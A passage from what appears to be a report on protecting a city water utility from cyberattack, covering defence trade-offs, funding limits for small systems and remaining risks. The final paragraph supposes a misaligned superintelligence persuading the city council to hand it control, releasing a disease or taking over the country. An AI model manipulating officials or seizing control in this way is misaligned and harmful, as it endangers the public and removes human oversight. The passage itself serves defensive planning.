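| Backups kept offline | High | High | Low, unless someone finds the original flaw |
| An AI defender | Medium | High | Unknown, because it may be too weak or disloyal |
| Threat of prosecution | Medium for criminals, low for foreign states | Low, since it affects only the AI's user | None |

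The city should start with measures that help against all three attackers. Taking the controllers off the internet, limiting what the pumps can do and practising manual operation would be worthwhile even if nobody built a superintelligence. US agencies already recommend disconnecting controllers where feasible. Strong passwords and patches should also be high priorities because they are cheap and attackers already exploit weak passwords and unpatched software.

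Small utilities have less choice. Kramer and colleagues count about 45,000 US water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer. A Senate bill proposes $600 million a year for water security. Split evenly among all of the roughly 50,000 systems, that would be about $12,000 each, which wouldn't pay for one full-time specialist. A small utility could afford better passwords and some manual drills, but probably not several layers from different suppliers.

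Some risks would remain even if the city adopted every measure in the table. A superintelligence might know a kind of attack that nobody has considered. It might attack the electricity supply or release a disease instead of targeting the water. It might also persuade the city council to reconnect the controllers and put an AI in charge of them. If it took lasting control of the country, the city's spare parts and backups would no longer matter. Defences elsewhere could reduce these risks, but removing them would require preventing a misaligned superintelligence from arising, which no water company can do.
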